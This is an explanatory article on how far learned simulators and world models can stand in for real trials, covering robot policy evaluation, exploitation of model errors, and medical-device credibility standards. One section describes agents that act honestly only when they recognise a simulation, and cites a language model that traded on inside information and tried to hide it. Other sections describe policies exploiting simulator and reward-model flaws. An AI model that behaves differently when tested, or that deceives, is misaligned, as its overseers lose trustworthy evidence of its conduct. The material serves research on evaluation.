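These checks can reveal a large δ, but a simulator that passes them all may still be wrong about a new action. The bakery's price model, for instance, matched a year of sales perfectly but was wrong about a lasting price rise.

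With ordinary hospital records, Levels 0 to 2 still require the usual assumption about confounding, which is that patients with the same chart would respond alike to a given treatment, whichever one their doctors chose. Laudy, however, presents his own assumptions as a replacement for this assumption.

Laudy also acknowledges that when he wrote the paper, no language-model simulator had passed through all the levels for a specific causal question.

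### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Real trials of the new action remove the need to assume that the simulator's accuracy on another action carries over to this one. They are expensive, so researchers combine a few of them with many simulated ones. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed for problems with many predictions but few correct answers. For example, people can classify a small number of galaxies by eye while software classifies many more.

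Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw cases, such as combinations of an object and a starting position, from the range on which the policy is to be judged.
2. Run the policy on all of them in the simulator.
3. Choose n of the cases at random and run the policy on those with the real robot too.
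4. Take the simulated average and add the average gap between the real and simulated results in the n paired trials.

If Y is a real result and f the simulated result for the same case, the estimate is

(average of f over all cases) + (average of Y − f over the n paired cases).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, the robot succeeds 28 times (56%) and the simulator predicts 34 successes (68%). The simulator overestimates success by 12 points in these trials, so the corrected estimate of the robot's real success rate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

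The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is badly biased, because the same bias appears in both terms and cancels. A poor simulator does make the estimate less precise, as a poor prognostic model does in a placebo-controlled drug trial.

The precision depends on how often the robot and the simulator agree in individual trials. If a policy succeeds half the time both on the robot and in the simulator, the success rate estimated from n real trials alone has a variance of 0.25/n. The gap Y − f in a paired trial is 0 if the two results agree, 1 if only the robot succeeds, and −1 if only the simulated robot does. If they agree in 80% of trials, the gap has a variance of 0.20, so with a very large number of simulated runs the estimate has a variance of 0.20/n. With 50 paired trials, the standard error falls only from 7.1 to 6.3 percentage points. If they agree in 95% of trials,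 the gap's variance is 0.05 and the standard error is 3.2 points.

If a simulator agrees with the robot in fewer than 75% of cases, this estimate is worse than one from the real trials alone. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying f by a number β in both parts of the formula, which gives the simulated results less weight. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with the best β and unlimited simulated runs, the variance is 1 − r² times that of the real trials alone, where r is the correlation between real and simulated results. Prognostic scores reduce the size of a drug trial by the same factor. For 80% agreement, r is 0.6 and the variance falls to 0.16/n.

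The table shows how many paired trials are as informative as 100 real trials without a simulator, for the same policy.

| Cases in which robot and simulator agree | Pairs needed, full weight | Pairs needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 70% | 120 | 84 |
| 80% | 80 | 64 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 |

1X calculated that a world model with 70% accuracy on single attempts could usually pick the better of two robot policies. By this table, the same model would replace only 16 of 100 real trials in estimating a policy's actual success rate. A high correlation across policies does not help here, because it is little evidence of which individual attempts will succeed.

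### How many real trials the correction has saved

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a photograph and rebuilt the table, cameras and arm in a physics simulator. They tested two policies. The first had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it with other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they had trained further on seven objects. They scored partial as well as complete success, and used 60 paired trials at a time.

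Luo and colleagues tested a self-driving system and a four-legged walking robot. The table lists the results in order of correlation.

| Test | Correlation between real and simulated results | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cars at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 138 pairs as informative as 807 real drives |
| Robot arm, tomato policy | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials |
| Robot arm, π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials |
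| Walking robot, error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Robot arm, π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The two results for π0 come from the same robot, policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others in both reality and simulation, which accounted for much of the correlation. When Badithela and colleagues left it out, the simulator could not predict the smaller differences among the other positions. A simulator's correlation with reality therefore depends on which cases are tested, and may disappear when those cases are less varied.

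More simulated runs help only up to a point. In the test with four starting positions, the improvement levelled off by about 500 additional runs. Beyond that, nearly all the uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials.

The driving result is much better than the others, probably because the simulator had an easier task. It rebuilt recorded drives, and the same policy controlled both the real and simulated cars, so the simulated car could stay close to what had happened. In a counterfactual replay, the car departs from the recorded drive, and the correlation could be much lower.

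For the walking robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. But training it took 50 of their 200 pairs, so the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

The two papers' methods also differ in their guarantees. Badithela and colleagues' intervals contain the true average at least as often as stated, even with few trials. They also tested a method like Luo and colleagues', using a second simulator in place of reality so that they could check the answers. That method's intervals could become less reliable as they added simulated runs, so a narrow interval may contain the true average less often than stated.

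*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar correction in a benchmark for delicate tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. However, most robot studies have no paired trials to use. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) finds that most results for agents that control robots by writing code come from simulation alone, and recommends that every report state how many paired real trials it has.

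Researchers can sometimes save more real trials by scoring each one in more detail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that scores how far the robot got, not just whether it succeeded, and stops testing once the evidence is strong enough, which saved about 45% of real trials. In one comparison, establishing a difference between policies took 80 trials when each was scored as a success or failure, but only 18 with a continuous score.

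### Choosing the cases for the real trials

The correction is valid only if researchers draw the paired trials from the cases they want to judge. Suppose a robot handles equal numbers of easy and hard objects. The simulator correctly predicts 80% success on the easy ones but predicts 60% on the hard ones, where the real rate is 30%. The simulated average is 70% and the true average is 55%.

If the paired trials are a random sample of the objects, the average gap is about −15 points and the estimate is about 55%. If the researchers use only easy objects because they are quicker to set up, the gap is about zero and the estimate stays at 70%. More paired trials with easy objects would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it.

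Badithela and colleagues could meet this condition only approximately because there is no large collection of real objects with matching digital models. They took their additional simulated objects from a separate online collection and removed those unlike anything in the real set. If the remaining objects were still easier or harder to pick up than the real ones, the estimate would be off, and the paired trials wouldn't show by how much. Road tests have a similar problem, because engineers often collect more data on unusual or dangerous situations than on ordinary driving.

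*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the need for pairs but still requires representative cases. It trains a model to predict real results from any available data, such as simulations, drives in other cities or tests of older policies. These data can be heavily biased, because they are used only to make the predictions. The final estimate is the average prediction over cases from the target setting, corrected with real trials from that setting that were not used in training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%.

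An average may also be the wrong measure. If a policy causes a serious accident once in 200 trials, 100 paired trials will contain no accident about 60% of the time. If the simulator shows none either, the average gap is zero and the correction doesn't reveal the risk. Even after 100 trials without an accident, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Luo and colleagues warn in *Sim2Val* that their method covers only average performance, and that safety testing must also examine rare and extreme outcomes.

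The paired trials must also use the policy that the researchers want to judge. If they measure a gap of −12 points with one version of a policy and apply that gap to the next, they are assuming that the simulator makes the same errors for both versions, which is Laudy's assumption again. To avoid this assumption, they need new paired trials for each version.

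## What happens when an agent is optimised against a simulator?

A simulator that accurately predicts how well existing policies perform can still be badly wrong about a policy trained to score highly in it. A search for high scores finds both good policies and policies that the simulator overrates, and the scores alone don't distinguish them. Model exploitation happens when a trained policy scores well because of the simulator's errors and does worse in reality.

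Robots have nevertheless improved substantially after training inside world models. In several of these cases, researchers also ran partly trained policies on the real robot and used the results to correct the model.

### Choosing the best of many policies

Errors in a simulator can mislead a developer even before any training, when she only uses it to choose the best policy. Suppose she has 100 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 50%. The simulator is right on average, but its score for each version has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test of the simulator would find no bias, because the 100 scores average about 50%. But the highest score will typically be about 62.5%, or 12.5 points too high, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

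| Versions compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 points |

Picking the winner is still worthwhile if the versions really differ. Suppose their true success rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner then scores about 17.7 points above the average version, and the developer should expect about half of that lead, or 9 points, to be real.

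The remedy depends on where the errors come from. If she ran each version only 100 times, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5 points, and fresh simulated runs of the winner would reveal the exaggeration. If the simulator models this particular version's grip on a mug incorrectly, fresh runs will repeat the error, so she needs to run real trials of the winner after choosing it. If she instead runs real trials of ten finalists and picks the best, the same problem returns on a smaller scale.

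This effect can arise in counterfactual replay when an investigator searches for an action that would have helped. Suppose a crash would have happened whatever the driver did, but the simulator has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a safe outcome for each alternative action. If the investigator tests only one alternative, chosen in advance, she has a 5% chance of being misled. If she tries 20, the chance that at least one appears to prevent the crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 it is over 99%. Errors in a real simulator are often correlated, which would lower these figures, but she should still report how many alternatives she tried. *CausalFlow* counts a step as responsible if any of several replacements makes the run succeed, a rule that would be much less reliable in a simulator than in an exact replay.

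### How a policy trains inside a world model

Training is a more powerful search than picking from a list, because the training algorithm can change the policy in whatever way raises its score. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies on simulated trials like those used for evaluation, but runs a group of trials from the same first frames of a real scene. The trials differ because the policy samples its actions at random. A second network, the reward model, scores each generated video 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training algorithm then makes the actions in successful trials more likely and those in failed trials less likely, and the process repeats.

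The size of each adjustment depends on the rollout's advantage. If rollout i receives reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

(Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Now suppose that in one of the two successes, the gripper missed the cup but the model showed the cup rising anyway. That rollout also gets 1.73, so the policy becomes more likely to miss the cup in the same way. The next group will probably contain more such misses, and the model will reward those too. Many world models have an optimism bias, so false successes like this are common.

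A policy can also exploit the reward model. In *WMPO*, the reward model scores short clips and counts the whole attempt as a success if any clip scores above a threshold. A policy could therefore earn the reward by producing one clip that looks like a success, even if the rest of the video shows a failure.

Training can also lead the policy into states missing from the recorded trials, and a test on those trials doesn't measure the simulator's errors there. Almost every imperfect simulator ranks some policies wrongly, and training makes the agent more likely to end up with one that the simulator overrates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them.

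### Fireballs that disappear

The best-known early case is in *World Models*, a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber that shares its title with the 2026 survey. Their agent dodged fireballs in a level of the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. They trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play, then trained the agent entirely inside that model.

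In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that extinguished the fireball. No movement has this effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually works by reaching states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. Their agent also received the model's internal state as input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model.

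Their defence was to make the learned game more random. A setting called temperature controls how much the model's predictions vary, and they trained an agent at each of five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the agent with the best simulated score. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did, so it could survive without a trick and had no reason to learn to dodge.

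More randomness helped because a trick that relies on an exact response from the model fails when the response varies. Too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from. Only scores from the real game showed the right amount, since simulated scores were highest at the lowest temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber could play 100 real games at each setting, but nobody could choose how much randomness to use in a patient simulator by trying five treatment policies on real patients.

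### A box that jumps into the hand

Larger models have not removed the problem. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. Their world model has 1.4 billion parameters, and they first trained it on 16.5 hours of recordings in which the robot handled objects without a fixed task. The reward came from a network that classified each frame by whether it looked like part of a successful demonstration.

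The policy exploited errors in the model in two ways. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The first may have worked because hands in a lifting pose usually held a box in the recordings, so the model filled in the missing box.

Amigo and colleagues then ran the cheating policies on the real robot. The real box stayed where it was, and the recordings gave the model data on what those movements actually do. They retrained the model on the old and new data, trained another policy in it, and looked for new exploits. Over seven rounds they added 4.4 hours of recordings. They also had people explore the model through a virtual-reality headset to find regions where it worked poorly, then collected more data there.

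After these repairs, the policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded 7 times, so the trials don't show that training in the world model was better. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard training algorithm, succeeded only once. All the policies trained in simulation used the repaired model, so the comparison also doesn't measure how much the repairs contributed.

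The method suits a robot that reaches for a box, where the worst likely result is failing to pick it up, but it would be unacceptable for a car whose policy had learned that pedestrians vanish when it accelerates. Amigo and colleagues present their approach as a safe substitute for training on a real robot, but the repairs depended on running policies on the robot despite knowing those policies were flawed.

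### Starting from recorded states

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that an earlier method called MBPO keeps rollouts short to give the model's errors less time to build up.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robot video. It starts some rollouts from recorded frames just before a critical moment, such as a grasp, especially in situations where the current policy failed. This way, the model doesn't have to generate the whole approach first. In tests, the measured visual difference between generated and recorded frames was 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512.

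In a follow-up, *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended this to multi-stage tasks by training a robot to package a phone in four stages. They started simulated rollouts from recorded states at the beginning of each stage and gave each stage its own reward. Success on the whole task rose from 30% to 75%. If the four stages were equally hard and independent, success at each stage would have risen from about 74% to 93%. The system also had a new world model and smoother exploration, so shorter rollouts explain only part of the improvement.

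Short rollouts don't prevent an exploit that works immediately, like the box that jumps into the hand. They can also hide failures that appear later. A policy might finish the first stage with a loose grip, collect its reward, and drop the phone in the third stage. Training for the third stage starts from recordings in which an earlier policy held the phone properly, so it may never include that loose grip.

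### Penalising uncertain predictions

Developers can also discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable. One way is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. The training algorithm then maximises

simulated reward − λ × disagreement,

where λ sets how cautious the policy should be. Wang and colleagues name MOPO and COMBO as methods that use conservative objectives to train policies from a fixed set of recordings.

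The robot in the earlier example succeeds on 60% of mugs when it grips the handle and 70% when it grips the rim. Suppose the models predict 60% for the handle and largely agree, so the penalty for disagreement is 2 points. They predict 75% for the rim but disagree more, because the data contain few rim grips, so the penalty is 20 points. The penalised scores are 58 and 55, so the robot chooses the handle, and its real success rate is 10 points lower than it would have been with the rim. If rim grips had really worked only 40% of the time, the same penalty would have prevented a bad choice. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) makes the general objection that caution protects the agent by giving up exploration and generalisation.

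A penalty has a further drawback in a replay. An investigator who wants to know what a rim grip would have done needs an estimate of its success, but 55 is a deliberately low score meant for choosing an action.

The more serious weakness is that a model's estimated uncertainty can be low where its predictions are wrong, which makes the penalty small where it needs to be large. Amigo and colleagues found an example in their own system, which pairs the large world model with a small, fast one. They generated eight predictions for each of 64 recordings that neither model had trained on, then measured the ratio of the predictions' spread to their error. The ratio should be close to 1 if the spread reflects the model's uncertainty well. It was 0.67 for the large model and 0.28 for the small one, whose predictions differed far less from one another than from the actual recordings. Policies trained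 only in the small model failed in all 30 real trials across three tasks.

Adding more models to an ensemble may not solve this. If none of the recordings shows a hand in a lifting pose without a box, five models trained on them may all predict that the box appears. Because the models would agree, the policy would receive no penalty for exploiting this error.

### Retraining the model as the policy changes

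The humanoid team's repairs are one version of a broader method, in which developers repeatedly collect real data from the latest policy and retrain the model on it. Zhu and colleagues take a first step towards this by training their world model on real attempts by the policy they want to improve. The model doesn't simulate that policy's failures faithfully unless its training data includes examples of them.

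Jiang and colleagues collected more data partway through training, using LIBERO, the set of simulated robot tasks, in place of the real world. They trained the world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, which had seen one demonstration per task. They then improved the policy inside that model, collected 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrained the model, and continued improving the policy. Average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. With the same 2,500 attempts, Zhu and colleagues' method reached 50.9%, and training directly on the attempts without a world model reached 44.6%. A flawed world model can therefore improve a policy much more than direct training on the same limited data.

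*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai et al., 2026) repeats the cycle on a real arm. The table shows how many real trials succeeded in each study.

| Study and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on a Franka arm | 46 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks on an AgileX Piper arm | 14 of 90 | 26 of 90 |
| Liu and colleagues, placing a cup on a plate | 4 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
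| Liu and colleagues, pushing a cube into a dustpan | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

These large improvements were measured in physical trials, not scored in the model that trained the policy. On the same tasks, Zhu and colleagues' method succeeded 58 times on the Franka and 17 times on the Piper, where its gain of three successes in 90 trials could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to better control of the model's errors, but their system changes the video model, the starting points and the retraining together, so the physical trials don't show how much each change contributed.

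In the first of two rounds, Liu and colleagues saw the policy exploit an error in the world model. It learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, where it doesn't push the cube into the dustpan, because the model mispredicted that movement. They added real attempts by this policy to the data, retrained the model, and trained a new policy from the original starting point so that it wouldn't inherit the behaviour. Across both tasks, successes rose from 12 of 60 at the start to 23 after the first round and 31 after the second. The overall gain is clear, but the second increase is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

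Their results also suggest that the most important data are near misses, in which the robot almost completes the task. When they left out the near misses they had deliberately collected, the share of videos that showed the correct outcome fell from about 90% to between 54% and 66%. A policy in training produces many near misses, and if the model shows them as successes, the policy will be rewarded for them.

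The main weakness of retraining is that each round fixes the errors that the last policy found, and the next policy may find others. A round with no visible exploit is encouraging, but a different training algorithm or a longer run might still find one. Long tasks are also a problem. Liu and colleagues left out tasks that need more than about 300 frames because the generated video becomes too blurred. Jiang and colleagues describe much longer tasks and mobile robots as underexplored. Jiang and colleagues also give no bound on how much worse a policy trained in the model might be than the best policy in reality.

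### Asking people which rollout is realistic

Running the flawed policy to see what happens is sometimes unsafe, so *RENEW* instead repairs the model using human judgements of its output. A person sees two simulated rollouts and chooses the more physically realistic one, which requires no skill at the task.

People choosing between simulated rollouts must be asked which is more realistic. Suppose one agent walks round a wall to reach the exit of a maze, while another passes through the wall and arrives sooner. Someone asked which agent performed better may pick the second and strengthen the exploit, but will pick the first if asked which rollout is more realistic.

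The method trains the model to give the preferred rollout a higher probability. If the model gives two rollouts probabilities a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is a/(a + b). Suppose the model gives the walk round the wall a probability of 0.1 and the walk through it 0.2. The predicted chance that a person prefers the realistic walk is 0.1/0.3, or one in three. If the person does prefer it, training raises its probability relative to that of the walk through the wall.

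Each answer contains little information, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask mainly about situations where an ensemble of models disagrees. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 of these answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of answers about randomly chosen situations. Learning a model from scratch this way took far more answers, about a million to match what a model could learn from 1,000 recorded moves.

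These results come from small games and simple control problems, and a program that knew the true rules supplied the answers. People answering instead would make mistakes, and video of a gripper is harder to judge than a maze. The maze test also measured how accurately the model predicted, rather than how well an agent trained in it performed.

Another weakness is that the method chooses questions using the model's own uncertainty. If every model in the ensemble predicts that the box will jump into the hand, the method will seldom produce a question about it. The rollouts also use random actions, which would rarely reproduce an exploit that needs a long, precise sequence. Developers could also show people videos of the exploiting policy, and anyone would recognise the jumping box as wrong. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious violations of physics, so plausible but wrong outcomes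 could remain, as they could in DreamTrue's videos.

### When the agent recognises the simulation

An agent's behaviour in a simulator can be a misleading guide to how it would act in the real system, even if the simulator responds correctly to every action. If the agent can tell the two apart, it may act differently in each. A language model running a simulated shop might detect the simulation because every customer replies within a second, or because the shop's bank has no other clients.

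Suppose such an agent gives customers false information in 10% of real disputes. If it recognises 80% of simulated disputes as simulations and always gives accurate information in those, it will give false information in only 2% of simulated disputes, however many the developers run.

If developers penalise false statements only in simulated disputes, the training rewards accuracy when there are signs of a simulation, but doesn't directly test what the agent does without them. The agent could therefore learn to be accurate only when those signs are present, without planning to deceive anybody.

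The error can also go the other way, because an agent may take risks in a simulation that it would avoid with real money. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which a language model, acting as a stock trader in a simulated company, traded on inside information and then tried to cover it up. The experiment may overstate what the model would do at a real company if the model treated the simulation as fiction, or understate it if the model suspected a test of its honesty. The paper leaves most staged tests of this kind out of its collection of 26 surprising cases and concentrates on behaviour that appeared while researchers were studying something else.

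Developers can test whether an agent recognises simulation by giving it a mixture of real and simulated records and asking which are which. If it does much better than chance, its behaviour in simulation is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. If it doesn't, the concern is smaller but remains, because the agent may act on a cue that it doesn't report. Pairing simulated trials with real ones can measure the difference in behaviour only if the agent treats the real trials as ordinary work. A supervised trial with a familiar set of test customers may look as much like a test as the simulation does, so records of the agent's everyday work are a better comparison.

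## When does a simulated check become a matter of judgement?

A simulated replay settles a dispute about what would have happened only if both sides accept the simulator. Otherwise, they end up arguing about its assumptions. They can test some of those assumptions and put limits on others, but a few are matters of judgement.

Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the packing area through aisle A or aisle B. Its route planner always avoids an aisle with a forklift in it, so when a forklift is working in aisle B, the robot takes aisle A. There it hits a cart that a worker is pushing round a corner, and the cart breaks the worker's ankle. The safety supervisor wants to know whether aisle B would have been safer despite the forklift. She rebuilds the scene in a simulator, sends the robot through aisle B 1,000 times, and sees five collisions.

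### What the supervisor has to accept

Before those five collisions count as an answer, she has to accept six things.

| Assumption | What it means here | How far she can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed start | The robot and the forklift were where the simulator puts them | Check against camera footage, and bound the rest by varying the positions |
| Dynamics | The simulated robot brakes and turns like the real one | Check with test drives |
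| Behaviour of others | The forklift driver would have reacted as the simulated one does | Bound by simulating very careful and very careless drivers, and argue about the range between |
| Horizon | Nothing important happens after the two simulated minutes | Check whether longer runs change the result, and argue about where to stop |
| Success scorer | The program counts the right events as collisions | Check a sample of runs by eye |
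| Pass mark | Five collisions in 1,000 is few enough | Only argue, preferably before the run |

A simulation can start from the wrong state even if every sensor works. A digital twin of the warehouse receives positions over a wireless network, and a late message can make it show the forklift where it stood ten seconds earlier. In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues use model checking, in which a program goes through every state a system can reach, to verify that a twin of an unmanned aircraft stays synchronized with the aircraft when messages arrive late or out of order. The guarantee covers a simplified twin, with readings rounded to whole numbers and time divided into steps. It also can't show that a sensor's reading was right.

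Test drives can establish the robot's dynamics only if the robot is still in the condition it was in on the day being simulated. If someone has replaced its brakes since then, the supervisor has to estimate how worn the old ones were.

The horizon matters because aisle B is longer. The robot might get through it safely but reach the packing area 40 seconds later than it actually did, just as a shift change fills the floor with people. A two-minute run could end before the shift change. A longer run would include it, but the simulator's errors would have more time to grow.

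Even the scorer involves a judgement. If the program counts only contacts above a certain force, it won't count a gentle bump into somebody's back. The supervisor can test whether the program applies its rule correctly, but she has to decide whether it is the right rule. Setting the pass mark is also a judgement, because no experiment can show how much risk is acceptable.

### Two simulators that fit the same records

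The robot's maker also has a simulator, and both simulators match the warehouse's records perfectly. In the maker's simulator, the robot collides on 10% of its trips through aisle B, so the maker concludes that aisle A was the right choice.

| Situation | Recorded trips | Recorded collisions | Supervisor's simulator | Maker's simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle A, forklift in B | 2,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
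| Aisle B, no forklift there | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Aisle B, forklift there | 0 | None | 0.5% | 10% |

The route planner never sent a robot into an aisle with a forklift, so the records contain no such meeting. In the supervisor's simulator, forklift drivers notice the robot and give way, but in the maker's simulator they often can't see it behind a pallet.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which records are enough to determine what an action would do. There must be no unmeasured confounding, and the records must cover the action in the relevant circumstances. The warehouse fails the second. It would also fail the first if a human dispatcher had sent robots past a forklift only after the driver waved and the wave was not recorded.

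A world model trained on the warehouse's security video would need another model to infer the robot's steering commands from the pictures, because the video doesn't include them. Yu and colleagues point out that in that case, even restarting the scene and trying another action generally doesn't isolate the world model's accuracy, because the inferred commands may be wrong too.

The supervisor and the maker now disagree about how forklift drivers react to a robot rather than about the accident. Wang and colleagues similarly say that in robotic manipulation, better prediction sometimes mainly shifts the burden to data, verification or testing. The shift can still be progress, because people can observe drivers' reactions but not what would have happened in aisle B that afternoon.

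### How engineers and regulators decide what is enough

Under established standards, how much evidence a model needs depends on its intended use and the harm a wrong answer could do. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) concludes that a twin should be detailed enough for its purpose, given the cost and the computing power available. A twin detailed enough for planning routes may therefore be too crude for assessing a collision. The report also calls for continual validation.

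The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) applies the same principle to medical devices in its standard V&V 40, first published in 2018 and now called VVUQ 40. According to ASME (2026), a model's credibility should match how heavily a decision relies on the model and the consequences of a wrong decision. According to ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation*, the standard divides credibility into 13 factors but does not give step-by-step instructions for any particular device.

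The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on that standard in its guidance for device manufacturers, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Its staff explained the nine steps in FDA's 2024 webinar of the same title:

- In the first three steps, the manufacturer states the question, describes the model's part in answering it, and assesses the risk of relying on the model.
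- In the next three, it plans what evidence to collect and argues that this will be enough. It can take the plan to FDA for comment before doing the work.
- In the last three, it collects the evidence, judges again whether there is enough, and writes a report.

The question must be about the real world and should be narrow. "Will the implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is acceptable, but "Is the implant safe?" is too broad. Likewise, the warehouse supervisor should ask whether aisle B has fewer collisions than aisle A when a forklift is working there, rather than whether the robot is safe.

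Model risk combines influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and consequence, which is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Both are low if the supervisor uses the simulator only to decide which test drives to run first, and high if it is her only evidence for letting robots drive among forklifts in fifty warehouses.

A higher risk calls for more rigorous evidence. For example, a manufacturer might compare its model with bench tests on one sample of an implant, on several, or on enough for a statistical analysis. A medium risk would justify testing several samples. FDA also recommends evidence that the software solves its equations correctly, which is separate from whether the equations describe the world.

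The guidance leaves much to judgement. It sets no level of credibility for any type of application, and manufacturers may define their own scales of rigour. If the evidence misses one of the planned goals, they may argue that it is still sufficient. One FDA scientist said in the webinar that this justification is "somewhat subjective sometimes" and that V&V 40 doesn't quantify the final credibility either. ASME likewise leaves the assessment to "sound engineering judgment". An FDA reviewer said that a model could in theory be the only evidence for a high-risk device, but that this would be quite challenging in practice.

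If either simulator in the warehouse case had learned its dynamics from data, it would not fit neatly into this framework. The 2023 guidance covers models built on physics or other first principles and excludes pure machine learning. For models that combine the two, FDA staff recommend separating the parts as far as possible and assessing each with the appropriate guidance. The National Academies found no reporting standards for validating AI and other data-driven models, and judged the methods for assessing their fidelity less mature than those for some physics-based models.

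In January 2025, the FDA published a draft framework for AI models in drug applications. Its seven steps, listed in Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025), resemble the nine for devices. The last step is to decide whether the model is adequate for its intended use. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI services to drug makers, the framework is still a non-binding draft.

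### Reliable proxies, or reliable for what?

Some developers think learned simulators can already replace many real trials. In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call world models a "reliable proxy" for real-world evaluation of robot policies. They ran more than 1,000 real trials on a two-armed robot and compared how four policies performed in reality and in generated video. On three of the tasks, the simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.41 for a conventional simulator built to resemble the real scene.

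Their claim is narrower than the phrase suggests. They want the simulator to rank policies correctly, and they say outright that they are not trying to reproduce a policy's behaviour one-to-one. Four policies are also a very small sample. Even if simulated and real scores were unrelated, a sample of that size would show a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in twenty.

The result also depended on how the actions were encoded. WorldEval feeds the video model the policy's internal representation of its next actions, instead of the commands it sends to the motors. With two other encodings, the correlations were −0.33 and −0.86, so the second simulator ranked the policies almost backwards. A developer with no real trials might not have known which encoding to trust.

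Yu and colleagues object to what they call claim/evidence mismatch, in which developers test one ability and claim another. For example, developers might test whether a model generates realistic video, then present it as suitable for choosing actions. Yu and colleagues argue that a model meant for decisions should be judged by whether it predicts the effects of changed actions, ranks policies correctly, and leads to better policies.

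Yu and colleagues reviewed about forty papers whose models plausibly serve such purposes. Only about a dozen tested whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly. Almost none reported how far a policy optimised in the model fell short of its simulated score, a direct measure of model exploitation. Yu and colleagues took these counts from their own summary tables and did not audit every paper in full.

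Their main remedy is a "decision contract", in which developers state the tasks, the policies, the form of the actions, the time horizon and the decision the model is meant to support. For the supervisor's simulator, developers might state that it compares collision rates on two routes, for one type of robot, over two minutes, with forklifts present. The contract would make it obvious that 5,000 matching trips are the wrong evidence if the robot never met a forklift in aisle B.

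Yu and colleagues also suggest example pass marks for tabletop robots. A model should order the effects of different actions correctly at least 70% of the time, rank at least 75% of policy pairs correctly, and predict success probabilities with an error of no more than 0.15 on a standard measure. They call these numbers illustrative and want researchers to set their own in advance for each field. A model that only just passed would still misrank one pair of policies in four, so a pass wouldn't settle a dispute about any particular pair.

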